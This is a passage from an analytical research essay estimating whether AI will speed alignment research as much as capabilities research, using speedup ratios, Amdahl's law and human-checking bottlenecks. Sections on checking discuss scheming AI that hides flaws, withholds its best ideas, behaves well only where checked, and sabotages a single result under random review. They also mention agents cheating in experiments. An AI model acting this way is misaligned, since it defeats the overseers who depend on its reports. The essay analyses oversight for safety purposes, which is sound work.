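*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, by an interpretability researcher, estimates the speedup for a whole line of research, which is more useful than a score on one problem. The researcher's team spent much of its time on a simple loop of running experiments on toy models, looking at the results and adjusting the settings, and fairly ordinary agents could do a lot of that. This changed the researcher's earlier view that only AI capable enough to be very dangerous could make safety research ten times as fast. The researcher guessed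 that AI had recently made the work 1.5 to 2 times as fast, that another 6 to 12 months of better tools could raise this to 3 to 5 times even if the models didn't improve, and that a tenfold speedup might need only somewhat better models.

Two months later, the author lowered the 3x to 5x estimate to between 1.5x and 2x. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. More of the work was now thinking carefully about what to try. This is one person's guess about one research agenda, but it is a reason to be cautious about the Anthropic experiments, whose results came mostly from small models that agents could train in minutes or hours. Another researcher replied that people do waste a ridiculous amount of time on menial work, but that handing it to agents isn't easy either.

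Technical workers in METR's survey estimated that AI had about doubled the value of their work, but the survey doesn't report results for alignment researchers separately. Another wording of the value question gave a median of only 1.4x. The median respondent also reported working three times as fast, but METR thinks value is closer to what matters. It suspects that some of the value estimates are also too high. Seven respondents gave answers of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

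Based on these reports, a 2x speedup seems to me a generous estimate for alignment research as a whole, at least for the first half of 2026. Better models have come out since, and a company like Anthropic may be getting a larger speedup internally. But 2x is far below the 6.7x that the worked example requires when capabilities also advance at 2x.

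## Would alignment research speed up as much as capabilities research?

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A generous estimate of the speedup in alignment research is also 2x. If both figures are right, the ratio of the alignment speedup to the capabilities speedup is about 1, but the worked example requires 3.3. Without a delay, a plan that starts from these figures works only if the ratio rises as AI improves, or if much less than ten years of alignment work remains.

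### Greenblatt's estimate

The most explicit forecast of the ratio is Ryan Greenblatt's, in the alignment roadmap for *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project lists under "Speculative Analysis". He expects safety research to go about three times as fast, on average, while AI's acceleration of AI research rises from 3x to 15x. The 15x marks the arrival of a superhuman coder. In one version of the estimate he uses a simple rule:

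**safety acceleration = (AI research acceleration)^0.6**

The rule gives 1.9x when AI research is at 3x, and 5.1x when it is at 15x. At 6.7x, the geometric mean of 3x and 15x, the rule gives 3.1x, close to his average.

Suppose first that all these figures are speedups of progress, like those in the formula. Dividing the alignment speedup by the capabilities speedup then gives the alignment work researchers finish for each year of capability progress.

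| Capabilities speedup | Alignment speedup under the rule | Alignment work per year of capability progress | Alignment work in three years of capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 1 year | 3 years |
| 2x | 1.5x | 0.76 years | 2.3 years |
| 3x | 1.9x | 0.64 years | 1.9 years |
| 15x | 5.1x | 0.34 years | 1 year |

At 15x, alignment researchers work five times as fast as they do today, but they get only a third as much done before AI reaches the next level of capability. With any exponent below 1, faster AI progress leaves less alignment work finished by the time a given capability arrives, unless someone pauses. The exponent would have to be about 1.44 to reach the worked example's ratio of 3.3 at 15x.

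During a pause in capabilities research, only the absolute speed of alignment research matters. Under Greenblatt's rule, a month's pause produces 1.9 months of alignment work at the 3x stage and 5.1 months at the 15x stage, which favours a late pause. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Alexander (2026) describes careful companies waiting until AI is on the brink of superintelligence. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if nobody can get a global pause in time.

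#### Are these figures labour multipliers?

The roadmap defines its 3x threshold as a multiplier on AI research labour. The 15x and the safety figure are probably labour multipliers too. The roadmap treats safety research as a product of labour, computing power and judgement. It predicts that AI will multiply safety labour by less than capabilities labour, but that safety research will gain more from each increase in labour.

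The second expectation could cancel the first. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, tripling AI research labour makes that research 1.8 times as fast. If a third of capability progress comes from larger training runs, which extra labour doesn't speed up, capabilities as a whole advance 1.6 times as fast. With fifteen times the labour, this overall speedup, C, is about 3.3. The table compares these speedups with the speedup in alignment research under several interpretations of the safety figure.

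| How to read the estimate | Ratio at 3x | Ratio at 15x |
|---|---|---|
| All figures are speedups of progress | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| All are labour multipliers, and alignment needs as much compute as capabilities (a = 0.55) | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| All are labour multipliers, and alignment needs less compute (a = 0.8) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| AI research figures are labour multipliers, but the safety figure is a speedup | 1.2 | 1.5 |

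So Greenblatt's estimate doesn't necessarily mean that alignment research falls behind capabilities research. On the third reading, which fits the roadmap's account best, the two stay roughly level. But even the most favourable ratio in the table is less than half of 3.3.

METR's result allows a rough check. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling in the pace of capability progress to the labour needed to produce it. If training runs grow no faster than before, doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. At a = 0.5, that takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates about 10x in total, with much uncertainty.

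Under the 0.6 rule, if AI multiplies capabilities labour by 10, it multiplies safety labour by 4. That would make alignment research 2 times as fast at a = 0.5 and 3 times as fast at a = 0.8. Dividing these speedups by a C of 2 gives a ratio between 1 and 1.5. The lower end agrees with what alignment researchers report. The upper end would hold only if Anthropic's alignment staff were getting considerably more out of AI than the researchers who have published estimates.

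Greenblatt expects safety research to lag slightly further behind after the superhuman coder arrives, though he is very uncertain. By then, people may struggle to get an AI to use its full ability on safety work, and precautions against a hostile AI may slow the research.

### Why alignment research might lag

A capabilities researcher who changes a training method can measure whether the model's loss fell or its benchmark scores rose, but an alignment researcher who makes a model behave better still has to work out whether it is safer or only looks safer. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues that it could be hard to know whether people have succeeded in reducing the risk.

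AI also improves less at work that is hard to check, because developers train models on tasks they can score. The roadmap says today's AI is better at coding and AI research than at safety research, although the two overlap. It raises particular concern about conceptual work. Philosophical arguments can rarely be tested decisively, and AI is already quite good at producing text that only resembles valid philosophy. Good judgement about safety research is also a new and unusual skill, so models may pick up less of it from their general training.

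Alignment researchers also have to prepare for systems that don't exist yet, while capabilities researchers can experiment on the systems they want to improve. In an online discussion of automated research, one participant who was otherwise optimistic about alignment agreed that this gives capabilities research better feedback today, but expected the difference to shrink once very capable AI was available to study. The other participant replied that scheming would still be hard to study then, because a scheming AI tries not to be caught.

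#### Which areas would reach 10x first?

A forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum was an attempt to weigh such considerations against one another. It predicted the order in which ten areas of AI research would reach a 10x speedup. Five were safety areas: interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (helping people supervise AI that may be more able than they are), AI control (getting safe work out of AI that may be hostile), and tests for dangerous capabilities. The other five were pretraining algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent), and the efficiency of training and running models.

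The author scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 meant easiest to speed up, and combined these scores with ratings from three AI models. The table shows the average of the published scores for each group.

| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capabilities areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
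| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.2** | **6.4** |

The author concluded that most areas of capabilities research would reach 10x before most areas of safety research. Agent scaffolding scored highest, at 7.4, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.0. Pretraining algorithms were the exception among capabilities areas. They scored only 5.4, below AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities, because pretraining research needs so much computing power.

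The result depends mostly on feedback and compute, which nearly cancel out. Poor feedback lowers safety research's average by almost exactly the gap between the two groups, so if both had equally clear feedback, their averages would be almost the same. Safety research's lower need for compute offsets most of that loss. If the author had given compute a little more than twice the weight, safety research would have had the higher average.

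That makes the forecast fragile, as its author acknowledges. He spent about a week on it and was unsure of both the weights and the scores. The forecast is also slightly too favorable to alignment research in the sense used here. AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest of the five safety areas, but neither makes a model pursue what its developers intend. The other three average 4.8.

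We also can't work out the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress just from which field speeds up first. If alignment research reaches 10x a month after capabilities research, the delay hardly matters. If it reaches 10x two years later, as in a scenario the author describes, capabilities researchers will have made twenty years of progress at the normal pace in the meantime. The author recognises this and says that cumulative progress is what matters.

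### What mathematics shows about checking

Results in mathematics show how far AI can get when a computer can check its work. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximation, also with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

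These proofs weaken one reason for expecting alignment research to lag behind capabilities research, the claim that AI can only recombine known methods. AI can evidently have new ideas, at least where a machine can reject the bad ones. The models in TasteVal's experiments produced no new components, but they had forty hours on one chip and were trying to improve a score.

Alignment theory is like mathematics in that theorists can make progress by thinking, so very fast AI workers wouldn't have to wait for chips. In the Effective Altruism Forum forecast, it scored a full 10 for being limited by labour rather than compute. But it lacks the good feedback that also makes mathematics suitable for AI, and its feedback score of 1.4 was the lowest of any area.

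The local smoothing conjecture was stated precisely 35 years before anyone proved it. Nobody has stated as precisely what it would mean for a large neural network not to be scheming. If someone did, the proof checker Lean could confirm that the conclusion followed from the assumptions but not that the assumptions were true of a real model, so even a flawless proof might not settle whether that model was scheming. AI might supply the missing definitions, but people would then have to judge whether they were the right ones, because a proof checker can't.

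Some of the success should carry over to alignment research. When researchers can state part of an alignment problem mathematically, the mathematics may now take less time than the rest of the work. One proposal for AI research assistants is to train models to work with proof checkers and to recognise when an argument is worth translating into formal language. A researcher could then find a gap in an informal argument in an afternoon, instead of building on the flawed argument for months. But alignment theory is a small part of the field, and most experimental work doesn't involve proofs.

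The larger hope is that the reasoning skills themselves carry over. The roadmap suggests training AI on problems whose answers are hard for the AI to check but that people can check afterwards. For example, an AI might try to rediscover known results in physics or economics, or design a rocket without testing it, and people would then see whether the rocket flies. If the AI learned to be right without constant feedback, it might also do better at conceptual safety research. The experiment would be worth running, but the proofs are little evidence of how it would turn out, because they come from a field where feedback is nearly perfect.

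### Why alignment research might keep up

One system may well be able to do both kinds of research, as OpenAI expects, since both involve writing code, training models and interpreting results. If AI gets equally good at these tasks in both fields, alignment research could speed up more, because it needs fewer chips to test each idea. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to ease the shortage of chips, but these would also reduce the computing power that many alignment experiments need, so they don't clearly favour either field.

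Capabilities research may also become slower to evaluate as AI improves. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum forecast pointed out that if an AI does well at most tasks that take a week, researchers need longer tasks to find out whether a change has improved it. They can accept slow experiments or look for a quicker substitute, which may be less accurate. Pretraining researchers already have a good substitute, because they can measure loss without giving the model any tasks. Research that only makes an existing model cheaper to run also avoids the problem. The commenter expected the problem to get worse for most other capabilities research.

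Many alignment experiments can stay short. The commenter noted that the natural test of whether an AI is aligned would be to let it run until it could easily take over, and then see whether it does. Since nobody can run that test, alignment researchers already rely on substitutes, many of which take minutes or hours. This is a good point about speed, but the experiments are short partly because they don't test the behaviour that researchers most want to know about. Some alignment work will also get longer, because anyone who wants to supervise an AI on a month-long project has to study month-long projects.

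Some safety work benefits from large amounts of mediocre AI output. For example, someone building a monitor for AI sabotage can use thousands of examples in which an AI inserts a hidden flaw into code, even if the flaws would fool only an amateur. Current models can produce such examples cheaply. A capabilities researcher gains little from a thousand mediocre ideas for better pretraining.

Alignment is also a younger and smaller field, so it may have more easy problems left. If it does, its researchers won't run into diminishing returns as soon as capabilities researchers, who are now using up discoveries at twice the old rate. This advantage is temporary, and it may help more in the first few years of alignment work than in the last few.

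The argument that alignment research depends less on compute than capabilities research does seems to me the strongest of these, because that difference already exists. But needing less compute helps only with work that people know how to check. If researchers can't tell which of a hundred low-compute experiments matters, running a thousand won't get them much further.

### Does safety research have a feedback loop?

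In a discussion of Carlsmith's work, one critic denied that safety research has a feedback loop comparable to the one in capabilities research. The critic saw no reason to think that AI would help safety research as much as capabilities research, or that less work remained on safety than on reaching superintelligence. The critic therefore expected capabilities advances to tend to widen the gap, keeping safety research at a permanent disadvantage, and considered a halt to capabilities research by far the most plausible way for safety to gain ground.

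Safety research doesn't make AI more capable, so the safety loop, unlike the capabilities loop, relies on capabilities research for its AI labour. A weak safety loop still exists. Anthropic's experiment in which Sonnet 5 helped align a slightly stronger model is a small example of one turn of it, but one turn can't show whether the next would be faster.

Another participant replied that the gap may not matter much once AI systems outperform top human experts at research, including conceptual research, and are aligned well enough to try hard at work nobody can check. At that point, this participant expected things to go fine if the company put 20% of its resources into aligning future models and 80% into capabilities, unless AI progress was very fast or alignment very difficult. The critic objected that the participant was assuming aligned AI from the start. That objection seems right to me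 for the early window, since people have to produce those first trustworthy systems before the window closes.

Alignment research could fall behind even if it isn't slower on average. In a separate exchange, one person imagined that safety research goes badly wrong in 10% of cases while capabilities research continues, and that the reverse happens in another 10%. The two fields would be equally fast on average, but the first 10% of cases could still end in disaster. The person replying thought the combined 20% was too high, because whatever disrupts one field would probably disrupt the other. Even so, an average ratio that looks sufficient doesn't guarantee that alignment research will keep up in the one attempt people will make.

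#### The share of resources

One sceptic of these plans points out that AI companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small minority of them to alignment. He expects the companies to treat human-level AI the same way. If they do, he thinks capabilities will probably outpace safety.

Spending a constant share of resources on alignment doesn't by itself lower the ratio. Suppose a company keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment. Today's pace already reflects that 5%, so if AI multiplies the output of alignment and capabilities researchers equally, the ratio stays at 1. As a reply to the sceptic noted, alignment research then keeps pace as its workforce becomes more powerful, though whether that is enough depends on how hard the problem is.

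Changing the share can change the ratio a lot. If the company raised alignment's share of both labour and chips from 5% to 20%, alignment would have four times as much of each. With the exponent of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use for parallel labour, and 0.5 for compute, alignment research would go about three times as fast, and capabilities research would slow by about 13%. The ratio would rise by a factor of 3.5. That would be just enough to meet the worked example's requirement if the ratio started at 1, but a ratio that started at 0.34 would reach only 1.2.

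A company may therefore gain more by moving budget to alignment research than by waiting for AI to become better suited to it. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the field can use four times the resources well, and no company has yet promised such a shift.

### Can developers raise the ratio?

Developers could also train AI specifically to help with alignment. One proposal is to have safety researchers rate how well a model helps with their work, then train the model on those ratings. Its author prefers this to building a generally capable AI researcher and then using it for safety, because the feedback would directly target the skills that alignment needs. A critic asked whether an AI that can collaborate on complicated subjects would also appeal to other people, including those who design data centres or do capabilities research.

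The main problem with most ways of raising the ratio is that they could also speed up capabilities research. The roadmap calls its own proposal to train better conceptual reasoning "capabilities research" and warns that it could speed up AI progress. It still makes a case for the training, because people will need AI with those skills before they can hand over to it. Training the skills directly might also let developers avoid raising general capability as far.

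Clearer feedback carries less risk of this kind, and it would reduce alignment research's largest disadvantage in the Effective Altruism Forum forecast. The forecast's author wants researchers to turn more safety problems into ones that can be scored, for instance by building models with known faults and checking whether a method finds them. Anthropic's experiments suggest that AI would make rapid progress on such problems. A poorly designed score would make alignment research look faster without making AI safer, so people would have to spend some of the time they saved building better tests. According to the roadmap, the tests are likely to be a substantial part of the difficulty, possibly most of it.

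Companies could also give their safety researchers a new model before anyone else. The forecast's author suggests a month of safety work with each new model before the company uses it for capabilities research. If capabilities researchers continue at full speed with the previous model during that month, alignment research gains only the new model's advantage over the old one. If they wait, capabilities research pauses for that month.

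### What ratio should a plan assume?

Nobody has measured the ratio between the two speedups. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data are mainly capability benchmarks, which may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose tracking measures such as the share of AI research spending that goes on capital instead of labour, which would help show how far a company has automated its research. Estimating the ratio would also require comparing progress in the two fields, but alignment has no equivalent of the capability index that METR used for Anthropic.

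Until someone does this, a reasonable range for the ratio is 0.5 to 1.5. The ratio could be in the lower half if AI remains poor at work that is hard to check. It could be in the upper half if enough of the remaining work is experimental, because alignment research needs less compute than capabilities research, and this could outweigh AI's weakness at hard-to-check work. A ratio of 0.34 seems too low, because it comes from treating Greenblatt's labour multipliers as speedups of progress. A ratio of 3.3 would require a large shift of resources towards alignment, or an advantage for AI in alignment research for which there is no experimental evidence yet.

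With three years of capability progress in the window and no delay, this range allows 1.5 to 4.5 years of alignment work. If more than 4.5 years of alignment work remain, the plan would need a delay or a different division of resources, however fast AI becomes.

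## Can many fast AI copies replace years of human thought and checking?

A company with enough chips could run a million copies of an AI researcher, but alignment research wouldn't go a million times as fast. Some steps can't start until earlier ones have finished, and adding copies doesn't shorten this serial time. People may also have to check the results, and adding copies doesn't help people read faster.

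### Thirty years on one idea

Nate Soares has argued that alignment needs a lot of serial time because its best researchers don't "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with a strong vision starts a new direction instead of speeding up someone else's work. Helpers might make one of these people twice as fast. Soares tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work on the same approach, and failed. He thinks this is because there are so many possible ideas that the few people with an intuition worth following rarely share the same one, and he doesn't blame the field for it.

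Soares illustrates the problem with a toy case in which every visionary's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Even with a hundred visionaries, the solution still arrives 30 years after the first one started. Soares admits that real approaches take different amounts of time, so extra people do help a little.

AI copies could help considerably by trying thousands of approaches in parallel. Suppose one approach in a hundred takes ten years instead of thirty. A single researcher has a 1% chance of picking it, but if a hundred researchers choose independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. Even then, the work would take ten years at human speed, and someone would have to recognise which approach had succeeded.

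In another of Soares's toy models, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of these divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other hundred are four pieces that take 25 years each, so the job takes at least 25 years however many people work on it. He thinks studying the behaviour of existing models divides well among many people, but finding the right concepts doesn't. In mathematics and physics, he argues, researchers often build a field around subtly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns the field well enough to see what is wrong and replace those concepts. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, even with many more researchers.

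One reader objected that engineering often goes much faster with more people, as in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Once someone works out how to solve it in principle, a great many engineers could share the remaining work.

### What faster thinking can and can't shorten

AI copies would also think faster than people. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* suggests they could be 10 to 100 times as fast. At 50 times, thirty years of thought would take about seven months. Soares's argument is therefore much stronger against large human teams than against fast AI. Because theorists don't have to wait for experiments, his argument is weakest for theory, the work he considers most serial. The mathematical proofs discussed earlier suggest that AI can already shorten some long chains of insight, at least when a computer can check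 the answer.

It is less clear whether AI can replace the new generation of researchers who throw out old concepts. A company can start a fresh copy in seconds, but it has the same training as the others and may be biased toward the same mistaken ideas. Training a new model differently might help, but would take months.

Experiments also limit the gain. Suppose five of the thirty years in Soares's toy case are spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast finishes the other 25 years of work in six months, but the whole approach still takes five and a half years, a speedup of only about 5.5x. Infinitely fast thinking would raise this to 6x.

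The same thing happens in a single afternoon's work. If a researcher thinks for an hour and then runs an hour-long experiment, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast cuts the cycle from 120 minutes to about 61. If the experiment takes three hours, the cycle falls from 240 minutes to about 181, a speedup of 1.3x. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* reports that a team ran into this problem when it moved from toy models to real ones.

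With enough chips, researchers can run ten variants of an experiment at once, provided none depends on another's result. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments also run at computer speed, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. But he warns that alignment experiments may come to need more computing power than they do now. If ordinary pretraining turned out to produce scheming models, alignment researchers would have to try other ways of pretraining. Four three-month attempts, each based on the results of the last, would take a year however quickly AI interpreted those results.

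Capabilities researchers also have to wait for training runs, which lengthens the window. Serial time is therefore a problem for the plan mainly if alignment research needs more of it than capabilities research does. This could happen, for instance, if alignment still needs several deep new ideas and capabilities research can reach dangerous AI without any.

### The limit set by human work

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, including ten days of checking results. If AI does the other 90 days of work 50 times as fast, that part takes 1.8 days. The checks still take ten days, so the whole project takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take ten days, so the speedup cannot exceed 10x.

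This is Amdahl's law again, without the earlier assumption that AI does its share almost instantly. If h is the share of the work that stays at human speed and s is the speedup of the rest, then

**speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)**

As s grows, (1 − h)/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/h.

| Share of work at human speed (h) | Speedup if AI does the rest 10x as fast | Speedup if AI does the rest 50x as fast | Upper limit (1/h) |
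|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1x | 3.8x | 4x |
| 10% | 5.3x | 8.5x | 10x |
| 2% | 8.5x | 25x | 50x |
| 1% | 9.2x | 34x | 100x |

When people do a quarter of the work, making the AI five times as fast adds little to the overall speedup. Reducing people's share from 10% to 2% triples the overall speedup if AI does the rest 50 times as fast as people would.

*Could we automate AI alignment research?* applies the law to Jan Leike's hope, expressed on AXRP, that automated researchers might do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". If he meant years of progress by the whole field, even one thousand years in a week is a 52,000x speedup, and people could spend no more than a week on research that would once have taken them a thousand years. If he meant years of one person's work, and the field had a thousand researchers, the speedup would be 52x and less than 2% of the work could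 be left to people.

The human share of the work includes more than checking. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague worries about alignment into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. He argues that AI can suggest ways to make a worry precise, but people still have to judge whether a suggestion captures what worried them. In March 2026 he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

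*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that progress in alignment will depend on building institutional capacity and not just on more capable AI. For example, a committee that needs two weeks to approve an experiment will still need two weeks when an AI proposes it. The paper therefore disputes forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

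#### Checking while the research continues

Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic because it assumes that people keep doing the same share of the work. Some of that work may be useful but not essential, and extra AI work can replace some of the rest. For instance, an AI could repeat an experiment five times so that a person doesn't have to puzzle over one ambiguous result.

Carlsmith suggests that automated research could also continue while people review it, with reviewers stepping in only when they find a problem. This would avoid delays, but people would still have to do the checking. If checking takes up 10% of the field's time today, research at 50 times today's pace would need five times as many people as the whole field has now just to check it. And if reviewers take three weeks to find a mistake, the AI will have built almost three years' worth of research, at today's pace, on top of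 it.

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* notes that human supervisors could limit progress because they are slow or because there are few of them. In its example, AI researchers invent new programming languages and write enormous programs in them, and a person then has to settle a debate about whether one line creates a vulnerability. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers with a large pile of AI-written research may feel pressure to hurry, which makes them miss more.

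### Why some alignment research is hard to check

How long a check takes depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith considers research easiest to judge when success means improving a number, such as a model's loss. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, because people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But they can test an interpretation with further experiments, and scientists have a good record of reaching agreement this way. He groups mathematics with experimental science because people are fairly good at checking proofs.

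The research he calls conceptual is the hardest to judge, because no experiment or proof can settle the question in time and people can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where people have a much weaker record. The category depends on how people can check an idea, not on how hard it was to think of. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test it.

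Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science. But part of it is conceptual, including working out how a future AI might go wrong, choosing a strategy, and combining all the evidence into a judgement that a system is safe. Developers need that judgement before they can rely on the next model, so they can't leave the conceptual part until later.

#### Judging the work and judging its author

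Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook can work through the equations or ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most people do some of both. A detective might believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

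Reviewers usually have good reason to think a human researcher is trying to get the right answer. They know less about an AI's motives. Even an AI that isn't scheming might appeal to its reviewers' biases, cheat on a test, or produce work they don't know how to assess.

Capabilities researchers also have these problems, and Carlsmith takes some comfort from that. Companies have a strong incentive to solve them, and until they do, the problems slow capabilities research too. But while a company can try again after a bad result ruins a training run, it may not get a second attempt if a bad result ends up in the argument that a dangerous model is safe.

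He proposes automating the testable research first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed them could find them with AI's help. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities could use that AI to reproduce them. Or they could train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust it on even harder problems.

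Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher mainly through such experiments, without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful about one method he wants to test, splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. Someone still has to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The easier judgements also depend on shared assumptions, and there is no good existing method for combining them into one probability that the next model is safe.

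#### What scheming changes

Scheming would make all of this harder. A manager who reviews code for honest mistakes can miss a bug that an employee deliberately hid, and Carlsmith argues that reviewers need much higher standards if the author may be trying to sabotage the whole project. A scheming AI could also hold back its best ideas, so the research could fail to progress even if every result the AI handed over was correct.

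Good behaviour on easy problems would no longer be much evidence of good behaviour on hard ones, because a scheming AI has strong reason to behave well where people can check. Reviewers would then have to judge the work itself. Carlsmith thinks this might be feasible for experiments and proofs, but is less hopeful about conceptual research. For some arguments, people might have to redo most of the reasoning themselves, which would remove most of the speedup. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

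### Ways to reduce the human share

#### AI reviewers

If AI did nine tenths of the checking in the 100-day project, and did it 50 times as fast as people, the project would go 34 times as fast instead of 8.5 times. That would just meet the 33-fold speedup the worked example requires when capabilities research goes ten times as fast. But the AI reviewer would have to be honest and notice mistakes that the AI researcher missed. Two copies of one model may fail together, which matters because agents have already cheated in Anthropic's experiments.

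Some proposals have two AI systems argue about a result while a person judges the debate. Carlsmith doubts that this works when the judge knows too little. For example, a large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't assess new research in string theory, even after listening to AI systems debate it. He expects judging to be easier in the early window, because the AI researchers would only have to match top human experts, and human experts would be the judges.

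Developers could measure how much to trust an AI reviewer through an exercise that Bowkis and colleagues suggest. One team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team searches for them with AI's help. The exercise would show which kinds of errors the second team misses, though a scheming AI might hide its own errors better than the ones it planted on request.

They also suggest having AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to read. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and developers would train for accurate predictions. But accurate predictions would mean only that the condensed version was faithful to the original research, which might itself be wrong.

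#### Better tests

An automatic test can fully replace a human check if a higher score means a safer model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. They add that people have to select test questions again for more capable models because the old ones become too easy. People therefore have to repeat part of the work for each generation of models, and the generations arrive faster as capabilities research speeds up.

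AI could write the tests as well, but developers would then have to trust it much more. A flawed measure of alignment does more damage than a mistake in one experiment. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an agent designs such a measure, the flaw spreads to every later project that tries to improve the score.

#### Problems prepared in advance

People can also do some of their share of the work before the window opens. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* recommends having well-defined problems ready for large numbers of AI researchers. The Effective Altruism Forum forecast discussed earlier, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, says researchers should start on benchmarks and research proposals now.

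If people could do half of the ten days' human work in advance, the 100-day project would take 6.8 days inside the window instead of 11.8. Working in advance requires less trust in AI than the other proposals, because people still do the work. But they have to guess correctly which problems will matter, and they can't start checking results until the results exist.

### Trading trust for speed

The quickest way to reduce the human share is to check less. If people review a random fifth of the results in the 100-day project, reviewing takes them two days instead of ten. The project then takes 3.8 days, and the speedup rises from 8.5x to 26x.

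Suppose that one result in twenty is seriously wrong and that a reviewer who checks a wrong result notices the problem 80% of the time. If reviewers check every result, 1% of all results are wrong and get through. If they check only a random fifth, the research goes three times as fast, but 4.2% of all results are wrong and get through, about four times as many.

Random checks are good at catching an AI that cheats often. If it sabotages 20 results and can't tell which ones people will review, there is a 3% chance that all 20 go unnoticed. But if it sabotages a single result, there is an 84% chance that nobody notices, compared with 20% if people review every result. One sabotaged result could be enough if it is the test that clears the next model. Developers could check the most important results in full and sample the rest, provided that people, not the AI, decide which ones are important.

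It may also be reasonable for a developer to check an AI's work less if that work has held up under long and varied testing and other evidence suggests that the AI isn't scheming. A developer that drops checks because it is running out of time has no such evidence. It is relying on trust established under stricter checking, probably with weaker models, and is no longer collecting the information that would show whether that trust is still justified.

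The pressure to hand human work to AI grows as capabilities research speeds up. In the worked example, if capabilities research goes twice as fast as it would without AI, alignment research needs a 6.7x speedup. People could then still do about 13% of the work themselves, if AI did the rest 50 times as fast. If capabilities research goes ten times as fast, alignment research needs a 33x speedup and people could keep only 1% of the work. They would have to give up almost all their checks just when the AI was changing fastest. A six-month delay would let them keep 6%.

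## How much can a lead or a pause lower the required speedup?

Developers can get extra time if one that is ahead stops and uses up its lead, or if competitors agree to slow down together. Either adds to D, the delay in the formula. Using up a lead adds months at best, while an agreement could add years, but no such agreement exists as of December 2026.

### What a month of lead could produce

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much alignment research a careful group of developers could do if it were X months ahead of everyone else. In his scenario, the group keeps its lead until any further advance would create a serious risk of AI takeover. It then stops capabilities research and uses all its AI for alignment research until its competitors catch up.

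Finnveden assumed a language model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. On the same chips, copies of the model could together produce about 20 million tokens a second, with each stream of text running at about 50 tokens a second. He supposed that 100 tokens advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work, and that an AI researcher writes them as ten parallel streams of ten tokens each.

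A stream writes ten tokens, the equivalent of one second of a person's work, in a fifth of a second, so the AI researcher works five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of a person's work in a month. Its ten streams use a total of 500 tokens a second, so 20 million tokens a second are enough for 40,000 such researchers.

Finnveden's own answer was 15,000 researchers, because of an arithmetic slip. He took the total output, about 230,000 seconds of human research every second (from an unrounded 23 million tokens), and divided it by 15. But the 15 includes a threefold gain from working round the clock that isn't in the 230,000, so he should have divided by five.

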